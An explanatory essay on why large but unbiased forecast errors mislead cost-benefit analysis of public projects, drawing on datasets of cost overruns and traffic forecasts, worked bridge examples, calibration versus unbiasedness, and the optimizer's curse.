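# Why large but unbiased forecast errors mislead cost-benefit analysis

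## Net benefit, forecast error and the meaning of "unbiased"

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for deciding whether a project is worth doing. Analysts forecast the project's benefits to society and its costs, put money values on both, and compare the totals. Governments apply it to roads, dams, regulations and health programmes. In Britain, departments that propose significant public spending must follow HM Treasury's official manual, *The Green Book* (2026). The forecasts are never exact, but Flyvbjerg and Bester observe that most analyses assume they are more or less accurate and also unbiased. These are separate assumptions, because forecasts can be unbiased and still be very inaccurate.

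Suppose a county is deciding whether to build a bridge for £100 million. The bridge would bring its users £90 million of benefits, so building it would waste £10 million, but the county doesn't know this. It hires a consultant whose traffic model is unbiased. If five teams ran the model independently, they would forecast benefits of £60, £75, £90, £105 and £120 million, which average to the true £90 million. The county pays for only one run, which forecasts £105 million. Because this exceeds the cost by £5 million, the county builds the bridge, and the public ends up £10 million worse off even though nobody manipulated the forecast.

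### Net present value and the three decision rules

Costs usually come early and benefits late, so analysts first convert every amount to its value today. They discount each future year at a rate $r$, and the net present value (NPV, or simply net benefit) is the sum

$$\text{NPV} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{B_t - C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $B_t$ and $C_t$ are the benefits and costs in year $t$. HM Treasury sets $r$ at 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, which makes £1,000 five years from now worth £842 today. The benefit-cost ratio uses the same discounted totals but divides the benefits by the costs.

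HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented option called Willow. It costs £2 million upfront and just over £200,000 a year to run, and it brings benefits of about £785,000 a year for five years. After discounting, the benefits come to £3,540,000 and the costs to £2,959,000. The net present value is £581,000 and the benefit-cost ratio is 1.196.

Three rules turn such figures into decisions. A single project is accepted if its net present value is positive. The US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) treats net present value as the standard criterion. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) brought that circular back into force in place of a 2023 version. Among mutually exclusive options, such as four designs for the same bridge, the best choice is the one with the highest net present value,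 provided it is above zero. Unrelated projects competing for a limited budget are ranked by benefit-cost ratio and funded in that order until the money runs out.

The rule of ranking projects by benefit-cost ratio causes the most argument. The economist David Pannell defends it in Pannell Discussions' *322. NPV versus BCR part 1* (2019), provided that only money from the limited fund goes into the denominator. Costs to anyone else, such as businesses that must comply with a new regulation, are subtracted from the benefits instead. He thinks official guides that prefer net present value here are wrong more often than right. The rule can fail because projects can't be partly funded, a problem he considers minor. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a chapter of an online textbook from the University of Queensland, gives an example in which project A needs 400 of capital and has a net benefit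 of 550, project B needs 500 and has 675, and project E needs 100 and has 15. Project A has the best ratio. With a budget of 900, the county would fund A and B, which is the best combination. With a budget of 500, it would fund A and then E, the only other project that still fits, for a net benefit of 565, when B alone would have brought 675.

HM Treasury does not go as far as Pannell. It treats a ranking as a starting point, tells departments not to reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below a threshold, and says they should not use these figures to compare proposals with different objectives.

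Each rule uses point estimates, which are single numbers without a range. Willow's £581,000 enters the calculation the same way whether the analysts could be out by £20,000 or £2 million.

### Bias and dispersion

A forecast error is the gap between the forecast and what happened. The average error over many forecasts is the bias, and the scatter around that average is the dispersion, usually measured as a standard deviation. The table compares the consultant's model for the £100 million bridge (the "wide" model) with two alternatives. Each model has five equally likely runs, and the error in each run is the forecast benefit minus the true benefit of £90 million.

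| Model | Errors (£ million) | Bias | Standard deviation | Runs that lead the county to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | −30, −15, 0, +15, +30 | 0 | 21.2 | 2 of 5 |
| Narrow | −6, −3, 0, +3, +6 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 of 5 |
| Tilted | +14, +17, +20, +23, +26 | +20 | 4.2 | 5 of 5 |

The wide and narrow models have the same average error, but the county would build the bad bridge 40% of the time with the wide model and never with the narrow one.

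The tilted model does the most harm here, but it is also the easiest to repair. Once records show that the model runs £20 million high, the county can subtract £20 million from every forecast, which gives it the narrow model. Subtracting a fixed amount does not repair the wide model, and official corrections for forecast error mostly work by adjusting the average. HM Treasury, for instance, asks departments to measure their average past errors on similar projects and to raise forecast costs and lower forecast benefits accordingly. This corrects for the well-documented habit of optimism but does not narrow the scatter of the errors.

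### Unbiased and calibrated estimates

"Unbiased" sounds like a guarantee that a forecast of £5 million means £5 million on average. It is not, and a good deal of the trouble with cost-benefit analysis starts from that confusion. Write $m$ for a project's true net benefit and $V$ for the estimate of it. An estimate is unbiased if

$$E[V \mid m] = m$$

which means: hold the project fixed, repeat the estimation many times, and the estimates average out at the truth. An estimate is calibrated if

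$$E[m \mid V] = V$$

which means: hold the estimate fixed, gather all the projects that received it, and their true values average out at that estimate.

Nine projects are enough to show the difference between the two. Three are truly worth +4 (in £ million), three are worth −6 and three are worth −16. In each group, one estimate is 10 too low, one is exactly right and one is 10 too high. The three projects worth +4 therefore get estimates of −6, +4 and +14, which average +4. The estimates in the other groups also average to the true value, so the estimates are unbiased. The next step is to sort the nine projects by estimate.

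| Estimate | True values of the projects with that estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| +14 | +4 | +4 |
| +4 | +4, −6 | −1 |
| −6 | +4, −6, −16 | −6 |
| −16 | −6, −16 | −11 |
| −26 | −16 | −16 |

Only the middle row is calibrated. Projects with an estimate of +4 have a negative net benefit on average. If the county accepts everything with a positive estimate, it builds three projects, expects a total gain of 22 and gets 2. If it replaces each estimate with the average in the right-hand column, it builds one project, expects 4 and gets 4. It passes up two good projects, but it cannot tell them from the bad ones listed beside them.

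The figures in the right-hand column lie exactly halfway between the estimate and −6, the average of the whole list. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The harm from skipping it depends on the list. If the nine true values had centred on zero instead of −6, halving the estimates would have kept every positive estimate positive. The county would have built the same projects without shrinkage, but expected twice as much benefit from them as it should have. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes this milder case, in which the choices are sound but the projects are overvalued.

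One might hope for estimates with both properties. With any error in them at all, that is impossible, and the proof takes three lines. If $V$ is unbiased, then $E[Vm] = E[m^2]$. If $V$ is calibrated, then $E[Vm] = E[V^2]$. Put both into the average squared error and everything cancels:

$$E[(V-m)^2] = E[V^2] - 2E[Vm] + E[m^2] = 0$$

So only a perfect forecast is both unbiased and calibrated. In the example, the calibrated figures for the three projects truly worth +4 are +4, −1 and −6. They average −1, which is 5 too low. An analyst pooling many separate studies of the same bridge should prefer unbiased figures, because their average approaches the true value. A decision maker has the estimate but not the true value, so she needs a calibrated figure, which is the average true value of projects with that estimate.

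Calibrated estimates also stay calibrated after selection, because calibration holds at every value of the estimate. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) illustrates this by simulating 10,000 experiments and keeping only those with statistically significant results. Among these, the raw estimates are too high on average, but estimates that combine the raw figure with the correct distribution of true effects have errors centred on zero, however strict the cut-off. This result depends on having the correct distribution, which somebody has to work out in practice.

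Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, use "unbiased" more loosely, to mean that errors average zero over the whole pool of projects. They note that this is weaker than $E[V \mid m] = m$. Estimates that are unbiased in the stricter sense meet this condition, and so do calibrated ones. An agency that reports an average error of zero across all the projects it appraised has therefore not shown that its positive estimates can be taken at face value.

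Official guidance does not clearly distinguish calibrated estimates from unbiased ones. OMB tells analysts who use point estimates to use "the expected value (an unbiased estimate)". An expected value weights each possible outcome by its probability given the evidence, so it is calibrated if the probabilities are right. OMB calls it unbiased, which is a different property. HM Treasury defines its central estimate as the most likely value, which need not be calibrated or unbiased, although it allows an expected value instead. The most likely value can be far from the expected value. In *Dealing With Uncertainty*, another chapter of the Queensland textbook, a project has a 20% chance of a net benefit of 40,000 dollars, a 40% chance of 35,000 and a 40% chance of 10,000. The analyst's "best guess" is 35,000 dollars, but the expected value is 26,000.

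Even though the model was unbiased, whether building the bridge was a mistake or bad luck depends on what other projects with a forecast gain of £5 million turn out to be worth. If they gain on average, the county made a reasonable decision and was unlucky. If the typical bridge on its list is a poor one, as in the nine-project example, the county should have discounted the forecast before deciding to build.

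### When dispersion does no harm to the rule

In a benchmark case that requires four conditions, the size of the forecast errors does not affect the decision rule.

The estimates must be calibrated, and the net benefit must be linear in the quantities that the analysts forecast. A bridge that brings £3 of benefit per crossing meets the second condition, because average crossings times £3 gives average benefit, however uncertain the crossings are. The decision maker must also be risk-neutral. *Dealing With Uncertainty* gives the example of a person who does not care whether she gets 100,000 dollars for certain or an even chance of 50,000 or 150,000. Analysts commonly assume that governments are risk-neutral, though HM Treasury allows that a risky option with a high reward may be poor value for risk-averse decision makers. Finally, there must be no chance to wait for better information or to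 change course later.

Under these conditions, the expected gain from building, given the estimate, is $E[m \mid V]$, which equals $V$, and the gain from not building is zero. Building whenever $V$ is positive is therefore the best rule given the available information, whatever the spread of the forecast errors. Two projects with calibrated estimates of +£5 million should get the same decision even if one is sure to be worth between £4 million and £6 million and the other could be worth anything from −£45 million to +£55 million. The same reasoning applies to choosing the option with the highest estimate from several mutually exclusive ones. It also applies to ranking by benefit-cost ratio if costs are known, but not if they are forecast, because the ratio is not linear in cost.

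If forecasts are not calibrated, the projects that rank highest tend to be ones whose net benefit was overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. If net benefit is not linear in the inputs, average inputs do not give the average net benefit. For example, a bridge that jams on busy days is worth less, on average, than it would be if every day had average traffic. If the decision maker dislikes risk, or if the errors on many projects run in the same direction at once, a wide spread of outcomes is itself a disadvantage that the expected value leaves out. If the decision can be delayed, a wide spread can also make waiting valuable (economists call this option value), which a comparison of building now with never building does not count.

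Even when all four conditions hold, individual decisions can still turn out badly. Suppose a flood barrier has a 40% chance of a net benefit of £20 million and a 60% chance of a loss of £10 million. The estimate is perfectly calibrated and the expected net benefit is +£2 million, so under the rule the government should build it. If the government built a hundred such barriers with independent outcomes, about sixty would lose money, but the total gain would be around £200 million. An auditor who looked only at the sixty failures would find no evidence that any of the decisions had been bad.

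## How far forecasts miss in practice

The "wide" model in the bridge example had a standard deviation of £21 million around a true benefit of £90 million, or a little under a quarter of that benefit. Real forecasts are about that wide or wider. In the largest collection of road traffic forecasts, the errors have a standard deviation of 25% of the forecast. For the construction costs of roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, the standard deviation ranges from 30% to 62%. Many of these forecasts are also biased, so measuring the harm done by the spread alone requires separating it from the bias.

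### Large public projects

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, collected records of 2,062 public projects of eight types in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. After removing inflation, they divided the actual construction cost by the cost forecast when the government decided to build, so a ratio of 1.40 means a 40% overrun. They did the same for first-year benefits, measured in the planners' own units, such as passengers or vehicles. The last column below combines the two averages to show how much too high the forecast benefit-cost ratio was.

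| Project type | Cost ratio (projects) | Benefit ratio (projects) | Overstatement of benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 (6) | 0.42 (4) | 236% |
| Dams | 1.96 (243) | 0.89 (84) | 120% |
| Rail | 1.40 (264) | 0.66 (74) | 112% |
| Tunnels | 1.36 (48) | 0.81 (23) | 68% |
| Power plants | 1.36 (100) | 0.94 (23) | 45% |
| Bridges | 1.32 (49) | 0.96 (26) | 38% |
| Buildings | 1.36 (24) | 0.99 (20) | 37% |
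| Roads | 1.24 (869) | 0.96 (532) | 29% |

People often quote the overall averages as 1.43 for cost and 0.83 for benefits. Those are plain averages of the eight rows, so four bus schemes count as much as 532 roads. The weighted averages are 1.39 and 0.94, so the cost figure is nearly the same, but the average benefit shortfall drops from 17% to 6%.

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that forecasts overstate benefit-cost ratios by roughly 50 to 200%, depending on the type of project. Their averages fall within that range for dams, rail and tunnels, and above it for bus schemes. For the other four types the overstatement is below 50%, and for roads, which supply more than half of the cost records, it is 29%. These figures are rough because only 327 projects had records of both cost and benefit.

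The errors do not offset each other within projects either. In 80% of cases, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost. Denmark's Great Belt bridge was a large exception. It cost 45% more than forecast, but its benefits were 90% above forecast and it was profitable.

Some of this apparent bias could come from selection, because governments build the projects that look best on paper, and those tend to have forecast errors in their favor. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge this but cannot correct for it, since unbuilt projects have no final cost. They also suspect that agencies are less likely to release records of projects that went badly, so the true overruns may be larger than the measured ones.

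They conclude from the averages that the main problem with cost-benefit analysis "is not error, but bias", since random errors tend to cancel out. That fairly describes the total across many projects, but it doesn't help a county that has only one bridge to decide on.

### How much a correction for the average removes

Flyvbjerg and Bester report no standard deviations by project type, but the first version of their dataset, which covers 258 transport projects, includes them for costs. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2013) studied traffic forecasts for 27 rail and 183 road projects that opened in 14 countries between 1969 and 1998. They measured each error as actual minus forecast traffic, as a percentage of the forecast.

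With both the bias and the standard deviation, one can work out what fixing the bias would achieve. The root-mean-square error is a measure of the typical miss (square the errors, average them, take the square root), and it splits neatly:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{standard deviation}^2}$$

Subtracting a known bias leaves only the standard deviation, as with the tilted bridge model. The table also includes a newer and larger sample of road traffic forecasts.

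| Forecast | Projects | Bias | Standard deviation | RMSE | Reduction from removing the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail passengers | 25 | −51.4% | 28.1% | 58.6% | 52% |
| Rail costs | 58 | +44.7% | 38.4% | 58.9% | 35% |
| Road costs | 167 | +20.4% | 29.9% | 36.2% | 17% |
| Bridge and tunnel costs | 33 | +33.8% | 62.4% | 71.0% | 12% |
| Road traffic, opened 1969–1998 | 183 | +9.5% | 44.3% | 45.3% | 2% |
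| Road traffic, mostly opened since 2003 | 1,291 | −5.6% | 24.9% | 25.6% | 2% |

Rail passenger forecasts are the clearest case of bias. Traffic was on average less than half of what planners had forecast, and 84% of the lines fell more than 20% short, while none beat its forecast by more than 20%. Correcting the average would cut the typical miss in half. (These figures leave out two German lines that Flyvbjerg and colleagues treated as outliers. Putting them back shrinks the average shortfall to 39.5% and nearly doubles the standard deviation, to 52.4%, so with samples this small the measured spread is itself quite uncertain.)

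Bridges and tunnels cost a third more than forecast on average. This is a serious bias, but removing it would still leave almost nine-tenths of the typical error.

Correcting road traffic forecasts for their average error changes them very little. Of the forecasts on record, they come closest to the pattern that looks harmless, being right on average but wrong in individual cases.

### Road traffic: a small bias and a wide spread

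Half of the 183 roads in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' sample missed their traffic forecast by more than 20%, and a quarter missed by more than 40%. Traffic was more than 20% above forecast on 28.4% of the roads and more than 20% below on 21.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say simple uncertainty would account for a pattern like this, but they don't think it can explain the rail forecasts.

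Overestimates and underestimates both cost money. Planners of Bangkok's two-billion-dollar Skytrain forecast 2.5 times as many passengers as came, and the railway ended up with platforms too long for its trains and idle carriages in the depot. Britain's National Audit Office found roads that planners had made too small because they had forecast too little traffic. Widening a busy road later costs much more than building it wide at the start.

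The newer sample comes from *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (Erhardt, Hoque and colleagues, 2020), a report for the NCHRP, the research programme of the US state highway agencies. The report compares opening-year forecasts with traffic counts for 1,291 projects in six American states and four European countries. On average, traffic was about 6% below forecast. The mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of the miss, was 17%. For a road with a forecast of 30,000 vehicles a day, Erhardt and colleagues estimate that actual traffic will fall between about 17,900 and 45,600 in 90% of cases. A forecast of 30,000 used in a benefit calculation could therefore reasonably be two-thirds too high or one-third too low.

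The small average error is less reliable than the wide spread. The National Academies, which published the report, give the average as −5.6% when each project counts once and +0.65% when each stretch of road counts once. The median project was 7.5% below forecast, lower than the average because some roads had far more traffic than expected. Many of the roads opened in the years of high unemployment after the 2008 recession, and adjusting for that moves the average from 6% below forecast to about 1% above. Forecasters seem to have assumed that the economic conditions at the time of their forecasts would continue.

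Traffic in Denmark fell during the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters recalibrated their models as if the fall would last. Traffic boomed again in the 1980s, and the average error in Danish road forecasts grew from 3% to 55% in about a decade.

This makes the average error an unreliable basis for correcting forecasts. If an agency had raised all its forecasts by the 9.5% from the older sample, and then built roads like the ones in the newer sample, traffic would have come in about 14% below the corrected forecasts, instead of 6% below the raw ones. The two samples differ in countries and types of project, so the change of sign does not establish a trend. But the agency would have had the same difficulty telling whether its old records still applied.

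British roads come closest to zero bias. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), written by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, has traffic records for 219 of them. The mean and median errors are both −1%, but one road in five still carried at least 22% less traffic than forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 25%, almost exactly the figure in the NCHRP sample. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not fully independent because the NCHRP sample also includes British roads.

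Studies disagree on whether forecasts have improved. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no improvement over thirty years, and road forecasts even seemed to get worse towards the end. Erhardt and colleagues found that forecasts had improved. *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* (McCahill, 2019) reports that the average miss in their data was about 28% for the 1990s and 17% overall, and that some of the best current models are down to 14%. However, the mix of projects changed over the same period. The older records are mostly of major new infrastructure, while the recent ones are mostly of routine work, and almost half of the database consists of forecasts for repaving. Traffic is much easier to forecast on a road that already exists, so part of the improvement probably comes from easier forecasts. For comparison, a study of 39 road projects in Virginia, reviewed in the NCHRP report, found a median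 absolute error of about 40%.

In the NCHRP report, 95% of the forecasts missed by less than half the traffic one lane can carry, so most of the errors were harmless for deciding how many lanes to build. This test is lenient for quiet roads, where traffic could double without filling half a lane. Passing it also doesn't show that a forecast was accurate enough for cost-benefit analysis, because a road can have the right number of lanes and still carry too little traffic to repay its cost.

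### What counts as the forecast

The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured against. Flyvbjerg and Bester use the estimate at the decision to build, because later revisions could not have influenced that decision. The UK figures are based on the estimate at the same stage but exclude the contingency, the reserve that planners add for things going wrong. On that basis, British roads cost 20% more than forecast on average, and one in five cost at least 37% more.

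Overruns measured against an estimate without uplifts and contingencies can overstate how far projects exceeded their budgets. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that, in the department's own rail research, project costs rose by only 7% on average from one stage to the next once the usual uplifts and contingencies were included. A table showing "20% bias" may therefore describe projects whose budgets already included a 20% uplift.

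The UK data also include estimates from earlier stages of planning. For roads, the median overrun is 16% whether it is measured from the first strategic outline, the later outline or the full business case. The overrun that one road in five exceeds falls across those stages from 108% to 64% to 47%. Moving back from the full business case to the later outline adds exactly 17 percentage points to this one-in-five figure, and moving back to the first outline adds another 44. The increases are identical for rail, bridges and tunnels, and buildings. That suggests one common adjustment was applied to every type, so the pattern across stages deserves less weight than the full-business-case figures.

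Mean and median overruns can also differ widely. The UK government's collection includes over 5,000 IT projects from around the world. The median project finished exactly on its cost estimate, but the mean overrun was 42%, even after excluding the most extreme 5% of projects at each end. Whether IT forecasts are "unbiased" therefore depends on whether the question is about the typical project or the total cost. The mean is the relevant measure for total cost, and a few very bad projects have a large effect on it.

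Researchers also disagree about whether overruns are forecast errors. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* reports a critique by Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who think policy makers have too readily accepted the view that overruns come from deception and optimism, rather than from changes in a project's scope between its inception and completion. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply in effect that scope changes are so common that planners should expect them, and that failing to allow for them is the error.

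The cause of a cost overrun doesn't change the gap between the estimate the government used to make its decision and the final bill, but it does change what the gap implies for net benefit. If a road cost 30% more because the government added two junctions, the junctions presumably brought some benefits too, whereas extra spending to deal with bad ground brought none.

### From forecast errors to net benefit

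All these figures are about construction costs and early traffic, and cost-benefit analysis is about net benefit. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, argues that the step from one to the other is much longer than Flyvbjerg and Bester allow. Välilä, who works at the European Investment Bank, writes their measure of the error in the benefit-cost ratio as

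$$\frac{B/C}{E[B]/E[C]} = \frac{Q_1/E[Q_1]}{CC/E[CC]}$$

where $B$ and $C$ are lifetime benefits and costs, $Q_1$ is first-year use, $CC$ is construction cost and $E[\cdot]$ marks the forecast. The left-hand side is what one would like to know and the right-hand side is what the records contain.

The two sides are equal only if several conditions hold. Benefits must be proportional to use, and use must stay at its first-year level for the life of the project (or grow just fast enough to offset discounting). Market prices must reflect social value, and there can be no side effects such as pollution. The project must also cost nothing to run and bring no wider economic benefits, unless those two happen to cancel. Flyvbjerg and Bester defend some of these conditions as approximations, arguing that projects with weak demand in their first year tend to have weak demand later, and that wider benefits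 are roughly proportional to traffic. Both arguments seem plausible for a half-empty railway but are weaker for a congested road, where one extra car slows all the others.

Even if every condition held, the formula would give only the error in the benefit-cost ratio and not the ratio itself, because the money value of each trip cancels out. Together, the averages of 1.43 and 0.83 mean that the forecast ratio is 72% too high. With that error, a project with a forecast ratio of 3 would have an actual ratio of 1.74 and still be well worth building, while a project with a forecast ratio of 1.3 would have an actual ratio of 0.75, so its costs would exceed its benefits. The records therefore show that projects cost more and are used less than forecast, but they do not by themselves show that the projects were mistakes.

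To test whether errors of this size necessarily make a project's costs exceed its benefits, Välilä assumed values for the missing quantities. He used forecast first-year benefits of 10% to 50% of the forecast construction cost, a project life of 25 years and discount rates of 4% to 10%. For example, if planners forecast a cost of £100 million and benefits of £20 million a year, the average errors change these to £143 million and £16.6 million a year. At a discount rate of 4%, the benefits are worth £259 million, so the net benefit is £116 million, compared with the forecast £212 million. If the forecast benefit were £10 million a year instead, the project would lose £13 million.

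Välilä then drew 1,000 combinations at random, and the net present value was negative in 12.5% of them. With the errors for bus rapid transit, the worst project type, it was negative in 49%, though the data for that type consist of six cost records and four benefit records. He describes 1.43 and 0.83 as weighted averages, but they are unweighted. Using the weighted averages in the same set-up would lower the 12.5% to about 7%, which would strengthen his argument.

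He is right that Flyvbjerg and Bester go too far when they call forecast cost-benefit analysis "worse than worthless", but his percentages shouldn't be read as failure rates.

The projects in Välilä's simulation start with very large margins. The forecast benefit-cost ratio is 3.5 in the middle of his ranges, where the first-year benefit is 30% of cost and the discount rate is 7%. Errors of 72% rarely turn such a project into a loss. But Välilä says that long-lived major infrastructure may well have a first-year benefit below 10% of its cost, and at that level the average errors produce a loss at every discount rate he considers.

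The other reason, which matters more here, is that his simulation gives every project the same forecast errors, a 43% cost overrun and a 17% shortfall in use. It randomly varies the size of the benefits and the discount rate, so it includes the bias in forecasts but not their dispersion. A project with a first-year benefit of 15% of cost has a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 2.3 at a 4% discount rate. With the average errors the ratio falls to 1.36, and the project still counts as a success. If use instead falls 40% short of forecast, with the same cost overrun, the project's costs exceed its benefits. Errors of that size are common. Among the 183 roads in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' sample, one in four forecasts was off by more than 40% in one direction or the other.

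## Choosing the highest estimates favours the overestimated ones

A small example shows how selection could produce some of the bias in Flyvbjerg and Bester's records. A county is choosing between two designs for a bridge, each truly worth £10 million. The consultant's estimate of each design is either £4 million too high or £4 million too low, with even odds, so both estimates are unbiased. The county picks the design with the higher estimate. That estimate is £14 million three times in four, when at least one is too high, and £6 million one time in four, when both are too low. The estimate of the chosen design therefore averages £12 million, which is £2 million too much.

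James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named this effect in their 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*.

### How the overestimate grows with the number of options

In Smith and Winkler's basic case, several options have the same true value, and their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centred on that value. The table shows how far the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average, in standard deviations of the estimates. The figure for fifteen options comes from *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022).

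| Number of options | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 15 | 1.74 |

Errors in road traffic forecasts have a standard deviation of about 25%, so choosing the highest forecast can greatly overstate a road's benefits. Suppose ten roads would each bring £100 million of benefits at a known cost of £80 million, and the benefit forecasts have errors of that size. On average, the highest forecast will be about £138 million, so that road's net benefit will appear to be £58 million when it is really £20 million.

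The curse does not depend on the bell curve or on the options being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write $\mu$ for true values and $V$ for estimates, let $b$ be the option that is truly best, and let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$V_w - \mu_w \;\ge\; V_w - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $w$. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so if the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the overestimate of the chosen option, must therefore average at least zero. It averages more than zero whenever the wrong option could have the highest estimate.

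Rival options often share some of their errors, which weakens the curse. Smith and Winkler mention plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on the same estimate of its reserves. In the two-bridge example, if both estimates are always high together or low together, the higher one is £14 million half the time and £6 million the other half, which averages the true £10 million. With bell-curve errors, if half the variance is common to all ten options, the average overestimate falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 1.09. Shared errors still distort the comparison with building nothing, because a traffic forecast that is too high makes every design look better than it is.

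### Disappointment and actual loss

The curse also weakens when the options differ in quality, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but first published the wrong figures. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced them, though Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years later, still reproduce the old ones. The gaps and overestimates below are in standard deviations of the estimates.

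| Gap between neighbouring options | Overestimate as first published | Corrected overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of one standard deviation, which is a substantial difference in quality, the corrected overestimate is more than twice the original figure.

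The notice cites an error in the simulation model but does not describe it. The old figures seem to measure how far the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option, when they should have used the true value of the option chosen. At a gap of 1.0, the decision maker picks the middle option about 22% of the time and the worst about 5% of the time, so the true value of her choice is on average 0.32 below that of the best option. Adding that to the old figure of 0.22 gives the corrected 0.54.

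In this sum, the 0.32 is a real loss because a better option was available, while the other 0.22 is only an exaggeration of what she could have had. When all three options are equally good, the whole 0.85 is exaggeration and she loses nothing by her choice.

Overestimates from repeated choices add up, so they also distort the total. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* considers a long series of two-way choices instead of one choice among many options. If a county redesigns twenty junctions, and at each one picks whichever of two equally good designs has the higher estimate, with errors of £1 million, each choice adds about £0.56 million of overestimate. The county therefore expects about £11 million more from the programme than it will get. Flyvbjerg and Bester argue that random errors cancel out, but this holds only across all forty estimates, not across the twenty that the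 county acts on.

### Overruns from honest forecasts

In a 2009 article, Flyvbjerg argued that if honest mistakes caused misleading forecasts, the errors would scatter more evenly around zero. Because the errors were mostly on one side, he took them as a sign of deliberate misrepresentation. Eliasson and Fosgerau, two transport economists, wrote their 2013 paper to show that one-sided errors do not imply deliberate misrepresentation.

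In Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, a government has a list of projects and a noisy forecast for each. The further a forecast is above some threshold, the more likely the government is to build the project, but other influences, such as politics, also affect the decision. Overestimated projects are favoured as long as the forecasts have some effect on the decision, and they think that forecast costs nearly always do, because money is scarce.

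For example, suppose the true net benefits of the listed projects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of £10 million. The forecast errors are independent and have the same standard deviation, and the government builds every project with a forecast above the threshold.

| Bar (£ million) | Share of projects built | Average forecast | Average true value | Average overestimate |
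|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 24% | 18.3 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 8% | 26.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

Their first proposition is that forecasts for the projects that get built are too high on average. Among projects whose true value is zero, the errors average zero, but only projects with positive errors clear the bar. The same filtering happens, more weakly, among projects of every other true value.

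The second proposition is that a higher bar increases the average overestimate. A project worth nothing must be overestimated by at least £10 million to clear a £10 million bar, and by at least £20 million to clear a £20 million bar. If a government responds to disappointing results by requiring higher forecast value before it builds, its projects will therefore fall even further short of their forecasts on average.

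The third proposition is that, among the projects built, the overestimate shrinks as the true value rises. A very good project will be chosen with almost any forecast error, while a poor one will be chosen only if its value is greatly overestimated. Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest using this as a test, since it requires data only on completed projects. But the test could not distinguish selection from deception if promoters exaggerate most when their projects are weak.

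The fourth proposition is that the projects built are better on average than the list as a whole, and that a higher bar makes them better still. In the table, the projects chosen with a bar of £20 million have both the largest overestimate and the highest true value. An auditor who judged the bar by the gap between forecast and outcome would conclude that it had backfired, even though it had improved the choice of projects.

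The second proposition is less general than Eliasson and Fosgerau state. Their proof holds a project's true value fixed as the bar rises, but ignores how the mix of projects that clear the bar changes. Suppose that 90 projects are worth nothing, 10 are worth £100 million, and every forecast is £10 million too high or too low with equal probability. With a bar of £5 million, the government builds 45 worthless projects and all ten good ones, and the average overestimate is £8.2 million. With a bar of £50 million, it builds only the ten good ones, and the average overestimate is zero. Raising the bar increases the overestimate when project values follow a bell curve, but can remove it when a few projects are far better than the rest.

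The first proposition has a similar gap. It holds for forecasts that are unbiased in the strict sense, but not for calibrated forecasts, which also meet Eliasson and Fosgerau's looser condition.

### A simulation with Swedish projects

To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau used the 461 road and rail projects shortlisted for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport investment plan. They treated the official benefits and costs as true and added random errors to create forecasts. They then picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast benefit-cost ratios, and repeated this with errors of different sizes.

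The errors were unbiased by construction. When their standard deviation was 0.3, the chosen projects cost roughly 15% more than forecast, and the forecasts overstated their benefits by about as much. When it was 0.5, both figures were around 30%. Competition among projects widened these gaps between forecast and outcome. When Eliasson and Fosgerau copied the list ten times over, set the standard deviation at 0.4 and picked only the top 10%, costs were almost 40% above forecast, and the forecasts overstated benefits by almost 30%.

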